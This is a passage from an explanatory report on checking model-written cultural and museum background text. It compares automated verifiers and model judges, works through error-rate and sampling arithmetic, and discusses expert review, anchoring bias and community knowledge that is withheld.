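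Consulting sources doesn't guarantee better verdicts, however. Zheng and colleagues compared verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of model-written texts whose claims people had labelled supported or unsupported.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims that it passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without search | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 48.1% | 69.3 |
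| FActScore | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer, with search | 35.9% | 74.1 |

*Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The four older systems with search all used GPT-4.1.*

With the same underlying model, three of the four older systems passed fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone, but SAFE passed more. All four had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 alone, which suggests that the three stricter systems also rejected more supported claims. The comparison isn't exact, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims worded closely to the annotators' version, and the systems split texts differently.

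Claude Opus 4.8 did better from memory than these four systems did with search, so a strong model's opinion is useful, particularly on well-known subjects. But the texts in this comparison weren't museum labels, and a model judge's memory is least reliable for obscure objects. Without a source, a person also has no quick way to tell whether the judge's objection is correct.

Retrieved evidence can mislead a verifier too. EAVer rated its confidence in each claim before deciding whether to search. In a separate test, its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence ones and only 67% of medium-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model searches broadly when a claim is only half familiar. Pages about Einstein's Nobel Prize, for instance, mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it. Museum pages similarly list the date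 of a work alongside dates for its purchase or exhibition.

### How many cultural errors model judges find

*JuICE* (2026) is the most detailed test of model judges on cultural errors. It contains 1,050 responses that three models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the countries' main languages. The responses are stories, creative ideas and practical advice, not descriptions of images.

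The researchers recruited 44 native speakers. Two people and two models separately marked the errors in each response. Human reviewers then checked every marked passage, and the researchers kept only those that all the reviewers agreed were wrong. This left 7,470 passages, which include mistakes of grammar and tone as well as cultural errors.

Ten models then had to find these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51 (precision 0.46, recall 0.55), followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.50. On the errors that people had originally found, no model had a recall above 0.48, so every model missed more than half. Stronger models released since then may do better.

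People also missed errors. Human reviewers accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that the two annotating models proposed, depending on the model, country and language, and many of these were errors that people had not marked themselves. A model judge is therefore useful for suggesting problems, even if it can't certify that a text has none.

Judges found some kinds of error more often than others. The six best models found 38% to 69% of factual inaccuracies about a culture, which are the errors closest to false record claims. They found 25% to 55% of wrong connotations, which are closer to interpretive claims. For example, one story set in Indonesia used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, and native speakers objected because the scent suggests spirits and funerals there. Models did worst at noticing when a response left out essential cultural context, finding only 19% to 31% of these omissions.

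The researchers also tried giving a judge labelled examples and definitions of the error types. With both, the recall of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. For two Gemini models, similar guidance raised recall by about 0.05 but slightly lowered F1. A builder who has people review every flag might accept this trade, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms but won't see errors the judge missed.

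Claim-by-claim checking did even worse than the judges in this test. The researchers extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the responses and treated any claim without support as an error. This method had an F1 of 0.20 with selected Wikipedia articles and 0.12 with Google Search, compared with 0.25 for the weakest of the ten judges.

The test is hard for this method because many of the marked errors concern grammar or tone, which can't be checked in an encyclopedia, and because stories often imply facts without stating them. For example, the program extracted the claim that multi-storey houses are common in Bangladesh from a sentence in which a character "hurried downstairs". Museum labels state their facts outright, so claim checking should work better on them, but *JuICE* doesn't measure this.

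In 2,122 sentences, Google Search supported a claim in a passage that native speakers had marked as wrong. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but wrongly presented it as specific to mourning the dead. Each part of a statement about symbolism can likewise have a source even though the meaning doesn't belong in that context. In Cao's study of the narcissus scroll, the flower did stand for loyalty to the Song, but the painter died before the dynasty fell.

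A much higher figure comes from a test with constructed errors. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, fine-tuned open models to identify, rate and explain cultural errors. On a test set where roughly half the texts had errors, their best model correctly judged whether a text contained one about 80% of the time. It was more than 10% better than GPT-5.

About 12,200 of the faulty texts in their data use wrong answer options from existing benchmarks, such as Christmas for the most important family holiday in China. Another model wrote errors into 8,300 more. Someone who knows the subject can often spot these substitutions quickly. But in real background text, an author model produces the errors as the likely continuation, and they tend to fit their surroundings. The two tests also use different measures, so the 80% here and the 0.51 in *JuICE* aren't directly comparable.

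Another weakness of the data is that Leiter and colleagues assumed the original benchmark answers were correct because people had checked them in some way. One benchmark consists of model-written statements that online workers had reviewed. If the workers missed a false statement, the new judge learned to accept it.

### The error rate after filtering

A builder can estimate how many false claims remain after a check. Let *p* be the share of claims that are false at the start, *r* the share of false claims that the check removes, and *f* the share of true claims that it removes by mistake. Out of all the original claims, *p*(1 − *r*) are false and survive, while (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are true and survive. The error rate among the surviving claims is therefore

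> p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the false claims that remain after the check equal 0.10 of the original claims, and the true ones 0.72. The error rate is therefore 0.10/0.82, or 12.2%. Removing half of the false claims reduces the error rate by less than half because fewer claims remain in total. Even if the check removed no true claims, the rate would be 0.10/0.90, or 11.1%. These values are illustrative, although an *r* of 0.5 is close to the best judges' recall in *JuICE*.

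| False claims removed (*r*) | True claims removed (*f*) | Error rate afterwards | Share of text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 12.2% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 15.2% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 26% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.8% | 58% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

*All rows start with 20% false claims.*

In the last row, the filter removes true and false claims at the same rate, so the text gets shorter but no more accurate. Builders can estimate *r* and *f* by having experts label a random sample before filtering. A count of rejected claims, such as CultureScore's 477 rejected questions, isn't enough because it doesn't separate false claims from true ones.

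Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge passes 30% of false claims. If the judges err independently, a majority vote of three passes 21.6% of false claims, and a majority vote of five passes 16.3%. But Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes. If all the judges give the same verdict on 60% of false claims and err independently on the rest, a majority vote of three passes 26.6%. However many judges the builder adds, the vote still passes at least 18% of false claims, because the judges all pass 30% of the 60% on which they always agree.

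### Repeated pages and missing records

Web pages can share mistakes in the same way. Suppose a checker thinks a date has an even chance of being right, and a web page is four times as likely to state that date if it is right as if it is wrong. One such page raises the chance to 80%. Three pages with separate sources raise it to 98%, because the odds multiply to 64 to 1. If two of the pages copied the third, the chance stays at 80%.

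A search program that counts pages would treat many copies of one source the same as many independent sources. A careful checker traces each page's information to its origin and counts each origin once, so a date given by a museum is one piece of evidence, however many websites repeat it. Publication dates matter too, because a page newer than the dataset may have copied the claim from it. Even reference works can contain generated text.

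A claim can also be true even when a search finds no record of it. Two researchers on Amatya's team labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged by web search. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted as supported but only 65% of those it had rejected.

Sometimes the program finds no support for a claim because it searched the wrong pages. Min and colleagues found that annotators had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul* because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the page on *Românul* does. In *JuICE*, 73% of the extracted claims had no support in the selected Wikipedia articles, but only 20% had none in Google Search results. More than 8,000 claims that lacked support in those articles therefore had some on the web.

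Other knowledge isn't on the web at all. Weavers may know what a pattern means, or a family may remember who carved a mask, without anyone having published it. A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when the sources are more likely to contain true claims of that kind. Suppose that 80% of claims are true and that a search never finds support for a false one. If the search finds 90% of true claims, a claim it doesn't find has a 29% chance of being true. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance is 78%.

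When the program marks a claim "not found", the provenance record should show which sources and languages it searched, and someone who knows the tradition should check the claim. Deleting every such claim would remove most true statements about the weavers while keeping most of those about Monet.

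## Checking claims with experts and community members

When a program can't find evidence for a claim, a person has to judge it, and the right person depends on the kind of claim. Any careful viewer can check most visible claims. For record claims, a builder needs a historian or curator who knows which documents exist and how far to trust them. For interpretive claims, a builder needs scholars, members of the culture or both, because a scholar may know what a motif meant in the fourteenth century, while a member of the culture knows what it means on a wedding gift today.

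### Errors that only a specialist notices

Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, gives an example from her own work as a historian. She asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book from 1938. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher, the publisher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. It also pointed her to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary, which she looked up and found to be real. In a later session, it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it gave her a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was in fact a neo-Nazi edition.

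She caught the errors because she already knew the material. The wrong author is a typical false attribution. Streicher was connected with the book, and a quick search would find the two names together, so a general fact-checker might pass such a claim. Her account covers a few sessions and gives no error rate.

Even claims about what an image shows sometimes need a specialist to check them. Waddington asked one system to describe an antisemitic German election poster, and it identified caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealised "Aryans". Yu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro described a Persian miniature as a Mughal one with elements of Hindu mythology. The script is in a Persian style and the miniature shows no Hindu deities, but a viewer has to know both traditions to notice. Any careful viewer can check colours, shapes and positions, but builders should send a specialist any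 claim that names a figure, a style or a type of object.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the text contains no false sentence to mark. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices, which environmental scholars have documented extensively. A newer model also left them out in March 2026. A reviewer who checks a caption sentence by sentence could miss a gap like this, so reviewers need a separate question about what the text should have included.

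### What the published checks measured

People checked the material in four datasets discussed earlier. The reported figures for three of them are about 98%, but they measure different things.

| Dataset | Who checked | How much they checked | What they checked it against | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQArt-Bench | "Expert annotators" | A random 25% of the questions | The image | Over 98% free of hallucinations |
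| CultureVerse | Ten annotators from a contractor | The test set | Their own knowledge and web searches | Over 98% correct |
| VULCA-Bench | Experts | 100 samples | Museum catalogues and art-historical databases | 98% of cultural facts accurate |
| TimeTravel | Historians, archaeologists and curators | All the descriptions | Museum archives, academic sources and their own expertise | No error rate |

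For VQArt-Bench, Alfarano and colleagues asked whether each question was factually grounded in its picture. A quarter of the finished benchmark would be about 3,600 questions, a large enough sample that chance variation hardly affects the result. The criterion matters more, because a question can meet it even if its marked answer is wrong. An annotator could confirm that the moon and the mirror are both in the painting without knowing which one "most directly underscores" a doctrine about the Virgin Mary, as the earlier question asked. Alfarano and colleagues don't give the number of annotators or their training.

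The CultureVerse figure looks different in the appendix, where Liu and colleagues list five separate checks:

| What the annotators checked | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The concept belongs to the country | 98.25% |
| The image shows the concept | 99.49% |
| Recognition question and answer | 98.61% |
| Knowledge question and answer | 96.52% |
| Scene question and answer | 93.18% |

The two lowest results, given earlier as error rates, are for the questions that depend on model-written background text. The annotators were aged 20 to 36 and had at least a bachelor's degree, in fields such as education, languages, computer science, public relations and history. Two of them labelled each item and a third verified it. If they covered all 31,382 test questions this way and shared the work equally, each person judged about 9,400 questions. At five minutes a question, that would take each person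 almost 800 hours, so they may have had little time to check claims that a web search didn't settle.

In their TimeTravel paper, Ghaboura and colleagues describe the most suitable reviewers but report the least about what those reviewers found. The February 2025 preprint refers readers to an appendix for details of the review, but the appendix contains only example objects. It doesn't give the number of reviewers or the number of descriptions they changed. Dataset builders who have experts edit generated drafts could publish the drafts with the final texts so that anyone could count the corrections.

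### VULCA-Bench, written by experts

VULCA-Bench uses no model-written background text. Yu and colleagues had specialists write 7,410 critiques of artworks in eight collections, which they call traditions. Annotators received each artwork's image, title, artist and period, and wrote a critique in Chinese and English. The English versions average 280 words. Each critique had to cover the benchmark's five layers, from what is visible to philosophical aesthetics, and at least 70% of the 25 to 30 topics listed for its tradition. The researchers removed 127 critiques that did not meet these requirements.

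All the annotators had at least ten years of specialisation. A reviewer for each tradition checked the critiques for coverage, cultural accuracy and consistency between the two languages. Annotators and reviewers settled disagreements by consulting authoritative sources, and sent the remaining cases, fewer than 2%, to a senior panel. The later audit was much more thorough for some traditions than for others:

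| Tradition | Critiques | Annotators | Audit | Agreement, visual and technical layers | Agreement, cultural layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 4,041 | 2, PhD in art history | Automated checks, comparison with catalogues, 5% by hand | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 2,042 | 3, PhD in art history | Automated checks, expert spot checks | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Japanese | 401 | 2, at least an MA in Japanese art | Automated checks, expert spot checks | 0.81 | 0.74 |
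| Islamic | 205 | 2, PhD in Islamic art | Expert review of every record | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mural | 201 | The Chinese team | Automated checks, expert spot checks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hermitage | 196 | The Western team | Automated checks, expert spot checks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Indian | 173 | 2, PhD in South Asian art | Random sample of at least 20% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Korean | 151 | 1, PhD in Korean studies | Every record by hand | 0.75 | 0.70 |

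*"Hermitage" covers Russian and European court art. The Korean figures compare the annotator with the reviewer.*

Workload is still a problem when experts do the writing. If the two Western annotators also wrote the Hermitage critiques and split them equally, each wrote more than 2,100 of them.

The 98% accuracy figure comes from a separate check of 100 samples against museum catalogues and databases such as Grove Art Online. Yu and colleagues call the figure an estimate and give a 95% interval of 93.0% to 99.8%. They took 14 to 17 samples per culture, so the 100 samples can't have covered all eight cultures. Each culture's sample is also too small to show much. If 18% of a culture's samples were faulty, a check of 15 would still find no errors about one time in twenty. Reviewers corrected 3.8% of the material on philosophical aesthetics and 0.5% on the visual and technical layers, which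 fits the expectation that interpretation is harder to get right.

The agreement figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance with the same formula that Goel and colleagues used for the similarity between models. Excluding the Korean critiques, the overall kappa is 0.80 for the visual and technical layers and 0.72 for the cultural layers. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to actual agreement of 90% and 86%. Both values are fairly high, but the annotators were deciding whether a critique covered a given topic, such as symbolic motifs. They could agree perfectly that "the broken bough mourns the fallen Song dynasty" covers symbolism even if the bough has no such meaning.

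Experts agree less when they have to judge quality. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, had experts score critiques from 1 to 5 on five criteria. On 299 critiques that two experts scored, agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.54 for coverage and writing quality, but only 0.35 for accuracy, depth and fit with the culture. Agreement that low is weak support for a claim that experts have verified a text.

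High agreement among checkers doesn't prove that a claim is true. Two curators who learned from the same catalogue may repeat its mistake, and two annotators who search the web may find the same wrong page. Agreement mainly shows that the instructions were clear and that the checkers applied them in similar ways. To establish a date, for example, someone still has to find a document that supports it.

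### Reviewing a draft or judging first

Most builders give reviewers the model's text and ask them to correct it. Because of an effect called anchoring, reviewers may then accept errors they would not have made themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled quotations from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlights already on the screen. Five people labelled each of the 200 quotations in every version of the main experiment.

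When people worked alone, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Suggestions also changed the results' content. For example, the number of quotations under the theme of basing vaccination decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

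The researchers then used the majority labels as an answer key. GPT-4's answers had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, and the same answers had an F1 of 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly when people had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

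These labels were matters of judgement, so some of the changes may have been improvements. The workers also had no special training. Studies of radiologists help address both problems because they use trained readers and images for which the researchers know the right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

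| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no results for reading without suggestions, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from no longer having a correct suggestion to help.

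A more encouraging result comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. False alarms from the AI reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study was small, and each percentage is based on 30 readings.

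Reviewers can also be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

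None of these experiments involved historians correcting museum labels. A radiologist has all the evidence on the screen, whereas a historian may have to search an archive. Doing so could weaken the draft's anchoring effect, but a busy reviewer could be tempted to skip the search. The size of the effect on background text is therefore unknown, but the risk is large enough to justify having reviewers form their own judgments first.

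*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a practical way to run such checks. Its annotators classified the speakers of short texts and saw the model's answers only after recording their own. Their original labels were usually right (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine categories), but the annotators often missed examples (recall was often around 0.5). The model found some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which it marked as relevant to the vegetarian category.

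A historian checking a caption could receive the image and the museum's record, then write down the maker, date, use and any known disputes before seeing the model's text. This takes longer than editing a draft, so a dataset builder who can't do it for the whole dataset could do it for a random sample and compare the error rate with the rate that ordinary reviewers find. If historians working this way find 6% of claims false and ordinary reviewers find 3%, the ordinary review is probably missing about half of the errors.

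### Keeping the errors that experts correct

Dataset builders usually keep only the final text when experts correct a draft, but Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues also kept the errors in Gut-VLM, a dataset of 1,816 images of the digestive tract (*Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*). GPT-4o wrote a report on each image, covering 12 diagnostic questions written by experts. Four experts then marked every sentence as correct or hallucinated and rewrote the false ones.

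Only 30.39% of the reports were entirely correct. Another 67.84% mixed true and false sentences, and 1.7% contained only false ones. A builder who threw away every report with an error would have lost more than two thirds of the reports, along with many accurate sentences.

The results also provide direct evidence that an author model keeps an advantage in wording after experts have corrected its mistakes. Khanal and colleagues compared reports from several models with the corrected texts:

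| Model | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Similarity of meaning, 1 to 5 | Diagnostic questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the author model | 0.87 | 2.97 | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 50.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, trained to write the corrected reports | 0.54 | 3.71 | 83.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, trained to tag and correct errors | 0.89 | 3.96 | 90.9% |

GPT-4o scored only 3 points higher on the diagnostic questions than the LLaVA model trained on the corrected reports, and it scored lower on similarity of meaning. But its ROUGE-L score was far higher, because the experts had kept much of its wording when they corrected the reports. Khanal and colleagues warn of this bias.

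The last row suggests that the tags are also useful for training. The model's high word overlap probably means it edits GPT-4o's drafts, so some of its accuracy may come from drafts that were already mostly right. An expert rated 30 responses from each version, giving an average of 3.36 out of 5 to the model trained to correct errors and 3.24 to the one trained to write reports. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table.

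With some changes, the design would work well for museum objects. A doctor can check most of a report against the image, but a curator needs documents, so each tag should name the source. Reviewers should also tag individual claims instead of whole sentences, and use a separate tag for claims they can neither confirm nor refute.

A builder would have to check the text again after turning it into questions. Khanal and colleagues had ChatGPT extract answers to the 12 questions from each report and found a hallucination rate of 4.29% in this step. They verified the extracted answers by hand before using them as ground truth.

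### How many claims to check

Few builders can have experts check everything, so they check a sample and estimate the rest. If a sample of *n* claims has a share *p* of errors, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% interval for the true error rate:

> [ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 4 errors in 200 claims, *p* is 2% and the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. The dataset's error rate could therefore be more than twice the sample's.

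The overall error rate can also be low even when many of the claims about one culture are false. Suppose a tenth of the claims are about one culture, 20% of those are false, and all the others are true. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% = 2%. A random sample of 200 would include around 20 claims about that culture, of which around 4 would be false. An auditor who looked only at the total would report about 98% accuracy. If the auditor checked each culture separately, the problem would be visible, but the sample would be too small to measure it well, because 4 errors in 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 42%.

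The remedy is to sample each group separately. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* claims is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of claims that an expert must check, without finding an error, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below *q*:

| Error rate to rule out | Claims to check with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
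| 1% | 299 |

The required sample depends very little on the number of claims in a group, unless the group is small. A tradition with 150 claims needs nearly as many checks as one with 4,000, and for the stricter limits the builder might as well check all 150. Sampling in proportion to the number of claims gives the least information about the cultures with the fewest claims.

An audit plan could follow these steps:

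1. Divide the claims by culture and into visible, record and interpretive claims.
2. Draw at least 59 from each group, with no more than one from any caption, since errors in the same caption are often related.
3. Give each group to people who can judge it, and have them research the point before they see the model's claim.
4. Mix in some claims that are known to be false, to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.
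5. Publish the result for each group, the reviewers' qualifications and the sources they used.

There are 1,416 claims to check across eight cultures and three kinds of claim. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 236 hours, which is a lot for a small team but modest for a benchmark that other researchers will use for years.

A group can fail this test even when its text is fairly good. If 2% of its claims are false, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error about 70% of the time. Builders can instead decide in advance to check 93 claims and allow one error. Passing that test rules out a 5% error rate with the same confidence, and fewer good groups fail it. Any group that fails needs a full review or a larger sample.

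The known errors planted in step 4 are used to estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, and dividing an observed error rate of 2% by 0.8 gives an estimated true rate of 2.5%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, so the best choices are mistakes that specialists have already found in the same author model's text.

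To get an overall error rate, the builder multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the dataset and adds the results. In the example above, with one group at 20% and the other at zero, a plain average of the two rates would wrongly give 10% instead of 2%.

Reports should also state whether accuracy is measured per claim or per caption. If 2% of claims are false and each caption contains ten independent claims, about 18% of captions contain at least one false claim. The dataset is then 98% accurate per claim but only about 82% accurate per caption.

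### Disagreement and private knowledge

Members of a culture may disagree about what something means, since regions, generations and families can use the same motif differently. The usual review procedures tend to hide such disagreement. In CultureVerse, a third annotator verified what the first two had decided, and in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, a theme chosen by only two of five people disappeared from the majority result. Such rules work for correcting a wrong date, but they can cause a minority's interpretation to be treated as an error. Yu, Wen and colleagues accept that more than one interpretation can be legitimate, and treat the expert's critique as a point of comparison rather than the only right answer.

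A small panel may include no one who holds the minority view. If 30% of a community holds a second interpretation, three members chosen at random will all hold the majority view 34% of the time. With nine members, the chance falls to 4%. Builders often recruit through universities or personal contacts, which makes a one-sided panel more likely. They can quickly ask each reviewer whether they know people who would explain the motif differently.

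When reviewers disagree, they may be answering different questions. One may be describing how a pattern is used in a particular valley today, and another what it meant in old texts. Adding the place and period turns the dispute into two compatible claims. A weaver's account of what the pattern means to her family and a text from five centuries ago are evidence about different periods, so neither can refute the other. If reviewers still disagree, the provenance record can keep both positions with their sources.

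Some knowledge should stay out of a dataset even if it is true. A community may restrict the meaning of a ceremonial object to initiated members, or regard a design and its story as belonging to one family. A reviewer from that community might recognise a generated explanation as false but be unable to correct it without revealing the real one. Having experts replace every false sentence works for Gut-VLM, but it would put such a reviewer in a difficult position. Builders should let reviewers reject a claim without giving a reason or a replacement, and should never count silence as approval.

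If community members choose to withhold information, the provenance record should mark it as "withheld" rather than "unrecorded", which would be inaccurate and might encourage others to go looking for it. Builders should also leave the information out of the answer key, because a question about it would reward models for guessing or for repeating what an outsider published without permission. A published source may help establish that a claim is true, but it doesn't show that the community agreed to its publication.

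For some objects, even the word "withheld" reveals too much, and the community may not want the image in the dataset at all. Dataset builders need to ask the community before they release anything, because they can delete an entry from later versions but can't recall copies others have already downloaded or used for training.
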